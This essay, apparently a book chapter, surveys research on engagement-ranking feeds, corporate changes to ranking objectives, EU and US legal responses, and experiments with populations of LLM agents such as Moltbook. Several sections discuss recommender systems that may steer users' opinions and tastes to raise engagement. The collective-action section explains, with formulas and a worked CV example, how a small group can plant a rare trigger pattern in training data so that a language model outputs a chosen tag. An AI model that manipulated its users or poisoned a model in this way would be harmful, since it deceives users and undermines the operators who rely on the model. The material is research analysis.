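Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Among other things, they were asked how angry each author seemed, how the tweet made them feel about their political opponents, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

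The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the chronological tweets varied. If anger followed a bell curve, for example, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet from the engagement ranking was angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
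| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking was good at what its designers built it to do, but it did little to give users what they said they wanted, and on politics it gave them more of what they said they did not want. This is better evidence that the system pursues a metric than a published design could be, because it comes from what the system selected.

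The anger was probably a by-product. Software that promotes posts it predicts will get replies will tend to promote posts that make people furious, because furious replies count too. More recent research on X (formerly Twitter) fits this explanation. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X's algorithm tends to promote posts that provoke anger and that reactions, especially replies, make these posts more visible. The same software would presumably promote calm posts if they began to attract more replies than angry ones.

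Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen if the ten tweets they said they most wanted had come first. These tweets were less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so the exercise only roughly indicates what a whole site run on stated wishes would be like. Still, it suggests that ranking by people's reflective preferences would not be a simple remedy for political hostility.

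Participants felt slightly worse about their opponents after reading the tweets that the engagement ranking had picked. That is a change in the user, but the researchers asked about it immediately after each tweet, and it may have faded within hours. However, the comparison with chronological tweets may understate the ranking's effect over the years, because the ranking had already influenced those tweets by shaping which accounts people followed and what those accounts had learned to post.

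### Switching the algorithm on and off

A longer experiment took place on X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a "For You" feed of posts selected and ranked by the company's algorithm. Working without X's cooperation, researchers led by Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to keep to it for seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study, which *Nature* published in February 2026.

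Users who moved from the chronological feed to "For You" became more active on the site, and some of their opinions moved to the right. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts in people's feeds by 2.9 points and gave more space to political activists and less to traditional news organisations.

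People who switched the other way, from "For You" to the chronological feed, showed no comparable change. The paper's abstract, which LaStoria (2026) quotes in *The Political effects of X’s feed algorithms*, offers an explanation: "For You" had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds contained those activists' posts. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on *affective polarisation*, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other.

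The effects of switching the algorithm on come from a minority of the participants. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that 76 per cent of participants already used "For You" before the experiment. Of the roughly 1,200 who did not, only those whom the researchers assigned to "For You" made the switch. They had been using the less popular feed and may have differed from other users in ways that affected how they responded. Compliance was over 85 per cent, but this figure was self-reported.

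Earlier experiments had found much less. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, the Facebook users engaged less and saw different posts, but their political attitudes stayed the same. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who reported the experiment in 2023, found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which they measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

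The study of X agrees with the 2020 findings better than Piotr Sankowski suggests. Sankowski, a computer scientist quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *AI zmienia poglądy polityczne użytkowników?*, thinks it undermines them. The 2020 experiments switched the algorithm off, and doing so had no comparable effect on X either. The study of X also found no effect on polarisation in either direction. It does cast doubt on a common inference from the 2020 experiments, that if attitudes stay the same without the algorithm, the algorithm never influenced them. The algorithm may already have changed which accounts a person follows, and its influence may continue through those accounts. The 2020 experiments still found no effect, which is compatible with a lasting influence on Facebook's users but is not evidence of one.

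Milli and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to every experiment of this type. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people hardly alters what everyone else posts. If millions of users have learned from a ranking that anger gets attention, a participant who switches to the chronological feed will still read angry posts. An experiment on individual readers can miss this effect on posting entirely, even if the effect is large.

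In another experiment on X, from 2025, researchers re-ranked people's feeds so that posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party appeared less often. The News Minute reports that participants' feelings towards their opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as they would normally change in three years. This is good evidence that ranking can affect, at least for a while, the kind of hostility that the other feed experiments had failed to shift. But the researchers' ranking targeted specific content and was designed to reduce hostility, so the experiment provides little evidence about what X's own ranking does.

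### Has anyone caught a system steering?

To show that a deployed system steers its users for the sake of its metric, a study must show that the users change, that the change raises the metric, and that the system makes its recommendations partly because of this effect. The study of X comes closest, since it found more engagement, shifted opinions and lasting changes in whom people followed, all in the same group of users. But "For You" could have raised engagement just by showing posts that people already found hard to ignore. If many of those posts happened to be conservative, opinions might have moved to the right as a side effect that did not itself raise engagement.

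To separate these explanations, the researchers could have given everyone the same feed for a month after the seven weeks. If the people whose opinions had shifted then engaged more than the others, the shift would have benefited the platform. That result still wouldn't show whether the software had learned to produce the shift.

The direction of the shift may also have causes other than learning. The News Minute describes an analysis of prominent accounts during the 2024 US election campaign. Views of posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, rose by 138 per cent after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, far more than views of posts by others. The company may have changed the ranking. But Trump survived an assassination attempt on the same day, and many people may have wanted to know what Musk had to say. Outsiders who have only engagement figures cannot tell whether the rise came from a company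 decision, a pattern the software learned, or public curiosity.

The best-known suspicion of steering, that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme politics, has also become weaker. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they may have wanted such videos before YouTube recommended any. The recommender system may still have contributed, since a subscription can begin with a recommendation, but YouTube is no longer the most obvious example of steering.

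In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Experiments on X have since measured some influence on opinions, large enough to matter in a close election. They have not shown the kind of manipulation seen in simulations, where software learns to change people because doing so helps it reach its target. Companies may have found signs of this in their own data, or looked and found none. For now, it is reasonable to think that large platforms pursue engagement and that their users change in the process. The claim that the software changes them on purpose is a plausible hypothesis.

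A company could test that hypothesis with a version of Krueger and colleagues' context swapping. It would train one copy of its software on the same users for months and move other copies to new users every day, so that those copies never gained from any change they had caused. It would then show all the copies the same viewing records and compare their recommendations. If the copy that had kept its users recommended more dramas that people stop watching one night and return to the next, that would suggest it had learned to give up some viewing now to shape its users' future tastes. The copies would have to learn separately for this test to work, and finding no difference would prove little because context swapping failed in the news simulation.

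## Who can change what a platform pursues

If the managers of the video site learned that their software was keeping people up at night, they could give it a different target within weeks, but they would find it much harder to predict what the site would be like a year later. Cristianini and colleagues doubt that a company can really control how such a system behaves, and they write that the participants have no more control over it than cogs have over a machine. Both claims can be checked, because two large companies have publicly changed their ranking targets and users have tried several ways to influence the rankings.

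### YouTube stops counting clicks

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender system favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Uploaders learned to use misleading titles and pictures, and viewers clicked, saw they had been tricked and left. In March 2012, the company began to favour videos that people would watch for longer. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to a 2021 post on the company's blog by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer who worked on recommendations. The managers kept the change and also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016, as John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters* (2018).

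Viewing would probably have grown anyway as more people bought smartphones. But the immediate fall in views is hard to explain unless the company could redirect the system. Its managers accepted that fall, although they had previously been trying to increase views.

The side effects were harder to control. Animators, who may need weeks to make two minutes of film, lost ground to people who recorded themselves playing video games for half an hour. In 2019, Bloomberg interviewed current and former staff and reported that employees had warned for years about false and extreme videos, but that executives had put engagement first. One employee had grouped far-right channels into a category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of categories like music or sport.

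YouTube never went back to clicks, but it added other signals, including surveys that asked viewers whether a video had been worth their time. In January 2019, it also began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. By the end of that year, according to the company, Americans were spending 70 per cent less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders could not check that figure, but if it is roughly right, the company could have reduced the problem substantially some time before it chose to.

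### Facebook starts counting comments

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal described how this worked, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook then adjusted the score for how close the people were. Before adjustment, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a political post with 10 likes and five long, angry comments would score 160.

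Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial motive, because people had been commenting and sharing less. Company researchers later found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it now spread further. One party in Poland told Facebook that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the new ranking. Staff wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

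The company reversed parts of the change. It stopped giving extra weight to posts about politics and health that its software predicted people would reshare many times. When staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, Zuckerberg would not agree if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, according to a 2020 memo. The Washington Post reported that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were no less active on the site.

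Haugen chose which documents to copy, so they may contain more bad news than a random sample would. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true. But the documents are good evidence of what its managers knew and when.

A company can choose a coded objective with a decision and some engineering, but to foresee the effects, it has to predict how millions of people will respond, including those who make their living by working out what the ranking rewards. Facebook's managers chose an objective in January 2018 and apparently could not foresee its effects. A year or two later, their own researchers had described the effects, so the managers no longer had to predict them. Cristianini and colleagues are therefore right that companies cannot program the behaviour of a whole platform in advance. But a company can correct effects it did not predict,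 as long as it notices them and is willing to act.

### How a small group can teach the software a pattern

A single viewer has almost no influence on what the software learns from millions of people, but a group whose members act together can have much more. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group must be.

Suppose freelancers upload their CVs to a job site, and its software learns from past examples to tag each CV with skills. A group wants the software to tag its members as database administrators. They put an unusual symbol in their CVs and attach that tag to them. If the software learns that the symbol goes with the tag, it will later apply the tag to anyone who uses the symbol. If the software learns as well as possible from the data, and the group can change both the text and the tags, the result is

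S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

Here α is the group's share of the examples, and ξ is the share of other people's CVs that already contain the pattern. S is the group's success rate, the proportion of CVs that would get the tag if someone added the pattern to them. A small group can succeed if the share of other people's CVs that contain its pattern is smaller than the group's share of the whole population.

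Suppose the group controls 1 per cent of a million CVs, or 10,000. One in a thousand of the other 990,000, or 990, also happens to contain the pattern. At worst, none of these 990 has the tag and each cancels out one of the group's examples. The group would then fail in 990 of 10,000 cases, or 9.9 per cent, so its success rate is at least 90.1 per cent. The table gives the guarantee for groups of other sizes using the same pattern.

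| Group's share of the CVs | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 98.1% |

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a language model more than 2,000 times on CVs from a real platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 CVs for training and 4,783 for testing, and the model could give each CV up to ten IT skill tags. The pattern was a rare small dash after every twentieth word. When the researchers changed both text and tags, they could control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 CVs, or half a per cent of the training data.

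Real users often can't choose their own tags, so in a second version the researchers added the dashes only to CVs that already had the desired tag. They had to alter about a tenth of these, or roughly 250 CVs for database administrators and 1,250 for software developers. The model then included the tag among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. The better trained the model was, the fewer altered CVs the group needed, so a company cannot protect itself just by training its model more thoroughly.

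A company that noticed the dashes could delete them with a line of code, though, and the experiment did not include a company that tried to counter the group. It also measured tags rather than jobs. *Performative Prediction* shows that a group's average gain in revenue is at least its success rate multiplied by the value of being promoted. If promotion is worth £50 to a freelancer and the group succeeds 90 per cent of the time, its members gain at least £45 on average. If the site's recommendations hardly affect who gets hired, the group gains hardly anything, however well its trick works. Users therefore have the most to gain from steering the platforms that have the most power over them.

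People also need a reason to join. Suppose success is worth 1 to a member, joining reduces a member's payoff by 0.2, and an outsider gets 60 per cent of the benefit without doing anything. Joining then adds only 0.4 times the success rate, so it is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 50 per cent. According to the table, a group with 0.2 per cent of the CVs can be sure of that. But until the group is large enough, everyone does better by waiting for others to join. Hardt and colleagues suggest that someone could pay the early members until the group sustains itself.

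More recent work drops some simplifying assumptions. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adapts the CV experiment to groups whose members make mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers two groups with different aims acting on the same system, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory for any number of groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives each group a minimum success rate that it can calculate without knowing anything about the others. These minimums held for models trained on artificial data and on altered US Census data. A group's success depends on the sizes of all the groups and on how far their aims agree, so rival campaigns could greatly weaken each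 other.

Music listeners may have a more practical method. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how fans could promote an artist by coordinating changes to their playlists. Changing one playlist has little effect, but changing enough of them can steer the recommendations while leaving what other listeners hear largely the same. The fans don't have to fake their preferences, because they want the song on their playlists. The paper leaves an app for organising the fans to future work.

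This is enough to reject the comparison with cogs, which cannot agree on a plan. But the freelancers change only what the software learns. It is still trained to predict tags accurately, just as a video site's software would still be optimized for viewing time if users coordinated their clicks. To change a platform's objective, users have to influence the company that runs it.

### Leaving the site or adapting to it

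Users and advertisers can threaten to withhold something the company needs. In June 2023, volunteers closed more than 8,000 communities on the discussion site Reddit, most of them for two days, to protest new charges for outside apps. The company kept the charges. In July 2020, more than a thousand advertisers stopped buying advertisements on Facebook over its handling of hate speech, but Facebook's revenue for that quarter was still higher than a year earlier. Advertisers had more success with YouTube in 2017. They left after their advertisements appeared beside extremist videos, and the company tightened its rules on which channels could earn money. These cases suggest that a boycott works best when the people who leave provide much of the revenue and the company can give them what they want without changing its business.

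Some users try to withhold signals from the software. Hardt and colleagues mention people who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the ranking doesn't count their disapproval as interest. This is sensible, but a few people doing this can't offset thousands who reply in anger.

Creators who adapt to a ranking probably influence platforms more than any protest does. Without coordinating, they made YouTube's videos longer and political posts on Facebook angrier, though many of them dislike the result. The Polish party could have gone back to cheerful posts, but that would have left the angry readers to its rivals. Cristianini and colleagues' claim fits these participants best, because together they change the whole system, but none of them can choose how it changes.

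### What European regulators ask of companies

Governments can put pressure on the people who set the objective. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes the act as the centre of the EU's rules for digital services. Platforms that recommend content must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to mental health, children and elections. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit.

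The Act lets a company decide what its software should maximise but holds the company accountable for the consequences. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding videos to the feed. It said these features could put users into "autopilot mode". In July, it reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, citing infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*).

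The European Commission came closest to dictating what a platform pursues in a further preliminary finding about TikTok on 6 November 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.

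Removing a signal doesn't necessarily change the objective. Software without data on how long a teenager watched each video could still use her likes and comments to predict which videos would keep her on the app. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, which may matter more, because a test could show whether the rabbit holes had come back despite the signal's removal.

None of these findings is final. TikTok called the latest ones "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In each case, the Commission holds the company responsible for how it designed the service and for failing to assess and reduce the risks. It does not hold uploaders responsible for what they posted; Thomas Regnier,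 a Commission spokesman, said individual content was a matter for criminal investigators, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*.

### What American juries have decided

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. People who say social media harmed them have therefore sued over features that the companies themselves designed. In the first such case to reach a jury, a young woman in Los Angeles said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

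In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn users of the dangers. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal. Because thousands of similar claims were pending, the verdict mattered more as a sign of how other juries might see the evidence than for the sum awarded.

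The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case is less relevant to addictive design because it was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and what Meta had told the public about safety. TikTok's agreement to pay $400 million, reported in Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, is also less relevant, since it settled a lawsuit over children's privacy.

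### If the platform is an agent, who is to blame?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, but it makes no sense to blame a machine. Cristianini and colleagues raise a similar worry about platforms. If an agent made of the software and all its users kept the woman with the dripping tap up late, there is nobody to sue, because that agent has no money and cannot appear in court.

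The opposite argument is that an agent is a hazard, and that whoever keeps it has to manage it. A tiger chooses when to attack, but in England and much of the United States, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful. An animal with aims of its own needs a better fence than a heap of sand does, because it will look for gaps. Likewise, a company that removes infinite scroll but still trains its software to increase viewing time should check whether people actually stop sooner.

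The second argument is better. Even if a platform is an agent, the company is still responsible for setting its objective and leaving it running, just as the directors were responsible for the commission that led their saleswoman to mislead pensioners.

But the comparison with the tiger leaves a problem about foresight. Everyone knows what tigers do, whereas Facebook's managers may not have expected their new ranking to make Polish politics nastier. It seems harsh to blame them for the first few months, unless they should have tested the change more carefully. It is much easier to blame them for what they left in place after their own staff reported the effects. Unlike a tiger's claws, users also make their own choices, and some stay up late because they are enjoying themselves, so a company should answer for exploiting a weakness but not for every late night.

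Current legal practice supports the view that the company must manage the hazard. The Commission and the Los Angeles jury both looked for decisions that a company had made, and neither had to decide whether a platform is an agent. Isola argues that addictive design is best understood as a configuration of the whole service, in which features, users' data and algorithms work together to keep people there. This is close to the system-level view of a platform, but under the Act the company still has the duty to deal with the risk.

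The two legal systems treat foresight differently. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, so internal documents are important evidence. A company might escape liability for an effect nobody could reasonably have expected. It might also be tempted not to investigate, since written warnings from its own researchers could be shown to a jury. Under the European Act, a large platform breaks the law if it doesn't look for the risks.

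## Platforms whose participants are AI agents

Most of the programs now called *AI agents* consist of a language model and software that lets it act, observe the result and act again until it has finished a task. A researcher can start a hundred of them with the same instructions, record everything they read and write, then change one sentence and run them all again. Nobody can return the woman with the dripping tap to the start of her evening and show her the three-minute guide first. When a platform's participants are AI agents, experimenters can therefore vary the micro level at will and watch what happens at the macro level.

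A thousand agents that run on the same model share its tendencies, so they may all do the same thing without influencing one another. Researchers therefore need to know what the agents would have done if they could not affect one another. They also need many runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same group may reach different outcomes from the same starting conditions.

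### New capabilities and new goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses "emergent agency" for the possibility that a collection of AI systems has goals or capabilities that the individual systems lack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, defines "emergent collective agency" in much the same way.

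The "or" in this definition makes it very broad. Two removal men can carry a piano that neither can lift, but nobody concludes that the pair has a goal of its own. Reid and colleagues' glossary defines agency itself as the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, so a population of agents that can merely do more than its members has "collective agency" in their sense without having agency. A new joint capability can still be dangerous, and they cite a warning that specialised agents might acquire a dangerous one together even if each is harmless alone.

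Two experiments are cited as evidence that populations of language models can have collective agency. In both, agents coordinated in ways nobody had specified in detail, but it is much less clear that a new goal emerged in either.

### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had language-model agents play a game that other researchers had tried with groups of people. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many others are playing.

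Suppose the target is 83. If all ten agents narrow down the range in the same way, they all name the same number, so the total is always a multiple of ten. They can alternate forever between saying 8, which gives a total of 80, and saying 9, which gives 90. They could reach 83 if, for example, seven agents said 8 and three said 9, but they have no way to agree on who will say which.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. He told all the agents that their goal was to help the group reach the mystery number, and advised them to start by halving the range. In the *plain* condition, he added nothing else. In the *persona* condition, he also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, he gave the agents characters and also told them to think about what the others might guess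 and to complement those guesses.

He then measured *synergy*, which is information that several things give together but not separately. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch gives you no information about whether the light is on, but knowing both positions settles it. The opposite of synergy is *redundancy*. If two thermometers hang on the same wall, reading one gives you the same information as reading both.

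For each pair of agents, Riedl divided the information that their present guesses give about their next ones into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy.

He also calculated a score for the whole group,

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

V is the group's error, the distance between its total and the target. Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target, and the sum covers all the agents. I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Suppose the group's present error provides 0.6 bits about its next error, and each of the ten guesses provides 0.04. Then S is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the group's present error predicts its next error better than the guesses do when taken one at a time and added up. Short records tend to inflate such scores, so Riedl compared them with scores from the same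 data after shuffling its time order.

On average, the group score was above this baseline in all three conditions. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed a significance test that about 5 per cent should pass by chance, so the result depends on pooling the groups. Significant synergy between pairs was more common. It appeared in 37 per cent of groups in the plain condition, 44 per cent with personas, and only 18 per cent where Riedl had told agents to think about the others.

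Another measure was how much the guesses of three agents revealed about the group's next error. It was clearly above the baseline only in the third condition, where agents had been told to think about the others. The agents in these groups also differed from each other more consistently, with some tending to guess higher than others. Riedl concludes that only these groups worked as an "integrated, goal-directed unit".

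These groups may have been "integrated", but the experiment does not show that they were more goal-directed than the rest. Riedl had given every agent the group's goal, and success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. The table shows how often groups succeeded when he repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups in each condition.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
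|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With three of the four models, groups of agents with personas did worse when Riedl also told them to think about the other agents. Qwen3's agents got stuck trying to reconcile the advice to halve the range with their uncertainty about what the others were doing, so Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

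Riedl finds that groups did better when they had both more synergy and more redundancy. He estimates that thinking about the other agents raised the success rate by about three percentage points through its effect on synergy, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. He acknowledges that he tested only one task and that synergy is hard to link to performance.

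Even a high success rate would not prove that the agents had taken on roles. In the earlier example with a target of 83, the group succeeds if exactly three of the ten agents choose 9 and the rest choose 8. If each agent tosses a coin to decide, the chance of this is 120/1,024, or about 12 per cent. Over ten rounds, the chance of hitting the target at least once is about 71 per cent, even though no agent has thought about any other. In a preliminary experiment with 7,150 groups, the odds of success were about 50 per cent higher at the model's most random setting than at its least random. Like Gode and Sunder's random traders, these agents may succeed partly because of chance and the rules of the game.

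Reid and colleagues write that no principal, meaning no person or organisation in charge of the agents, assigned the roles in Riedl's groups. That is true of the particular roles, but Riedl had told the agents to consider whether others were guessing high or low and to adjust accordingly. Every group given this instruction also had personas, so the instruction alone might not produce the same effect.

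The same pattern appears in groups trained to work together. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles. The agents formed hierarchies that changed depending on whether the box had to go straight or turn. The researchers chose the objective but did not program the hierarchies.

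AI agents can be rerun, which allows a better test for a group goal. Riedl could stop a group after five rounds, save its state, and continue from there many times with three members replaced by programs that always say 8. If the other seven reached the target more often than seven agents that ignored one another, they would be compensating for the change. Causal abstraction requires this kind of evidence, because the simple model, which treats the group as a single agent, has to predict how the group responds to interventions.

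### Conventions that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for conventions among AI agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, can be arbitrary as long as everyone follows the same one. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had both choose a name from a list, rewarding them if the names matched. Each agent had information only about its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Populations could also be biased towards certain names even when the agents showed no such bias individually.

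Unbiased agents can form a biased population if, after failing to match, they are slightly more likely to abandon one name than another. Suppose half the agents start with name A and half with name B, so a test of first choices alone would find no bias. Whenever two agents fail to match, the one that said B has a 60 per cent chance of switching, and the one that said A has a 40 per cent chance. On average, 55 per cent of the agents say A after one round, about 60 per cent after two, and 89 per cent after ten.

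Reid and colleagues count this study as evidence of collective agency, but it seems to show only coordination. The agents learned to match because they were rewarded for it. No population was trying to establish name A, just as nothing on Schelling's board was trying to separate the colours. The total number of matches is a better candidate for a collective goal, but it only adds up the matches that each agent was already seeking.

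Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority of agents, who always used a different name, could convert the rest of the population. The other agents switched because matching the minority had become the best way to score, whereas an agent whose goal was to keep the old name would have resisted. Developers still have reason to test agents in groups, because they could miss the collective bias if they tested them one at a time.

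### A social network for AI agents

Unlike the agents in Riedl's game, those on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, have no common task. Moltbook looks like Reddit, with forums, comments, votes and profiles, but only AI agents can post, and people can only watch. Most of the agents run on their owners' computers through a free program called OpenClaw.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the site's agents were interacting socially or only appeared to be. It uses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, when more than 120,000 agents posted in 5,400 forums.

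Most of the evidence suggests that they only appeared to be. In 91 per cent of the threads with comments, the author of the original post never commented, and in 86 per cent, no comment received a reply. When one agent responded to another, the other responded in return only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on a set of human platforms. Almost no comments received votes. Discussions had little to do with the names of their forums. The chess forum, for example, covered other topics but not chess.

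Zerhoudi and colleagues treat the median delay before a first comment, 55 seconds, as a sign that nobody had read the post. But a language model can read and answer a long post in that time, though a person would struggle to. The content of the comments is stronger evidence. They shared at most about 3 per cent of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, and a classifier found no argumentative connection in 65 per cent of cases. The researchers caution that the classifier was trained on human debates and may misjudge how agents write.

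Nobody knows how many people are behind the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that nobody was running large numbers of agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, which would average nearly 90 agents per person. The two counts cover different sets of agents, but the first is also weak evidence against large-scale operators, because one person can open many accounts. About 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

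*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) looked for preferences at the micro level by trying to predict which new forums Moltbook's agents would join. One method found users with similar records, much like the one that recommended tiling to Anna. Its top ten suggestions contained, on average, 1.5 per cent of the forums that an agent went on to join. Suggesting the most popular forums did better, at 2.3 per cent. The agents' self-descriptions were almost useless for prediction, even when they mentioned a specific interest such as cryptocurrency.

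Stable tastes, if the agents had them, should be easier to detect in agents with long records. But even for these agents, methods that tried to learn individual tastes did worse than predictions based on popularity. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the agents have weaker preferences than people do, which is plausible because many of them run on similar models and remember little between sessions. However, every method predicted badly, and one of the best used the forums an agent had already visited, so an agent's past was of some use in prediction.

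### What Moltbook's instruction files control

After its owner installs Moltbook's software, an agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Two other files describe what agents can do and what they must not do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived versions of the three files and compared the site before and after six changes. The first, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

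| Date in 2026 | Change to the files | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | posts that got any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | limits on an agent's first day | first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 per agent |
| 14 February | ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum | cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
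| 25 February | puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following | posts rose by 160%, and spam from 8% to 16% of posts |
| about 1 March | new checklist | posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. This conclusion is stronger than their figures justify, because posts of every kind fell on the main forum after the ban on promoting cryptocurrency. Going by the shares they report, posts on other subjects fell by about 79 per cent, almost as much as the banned posts.

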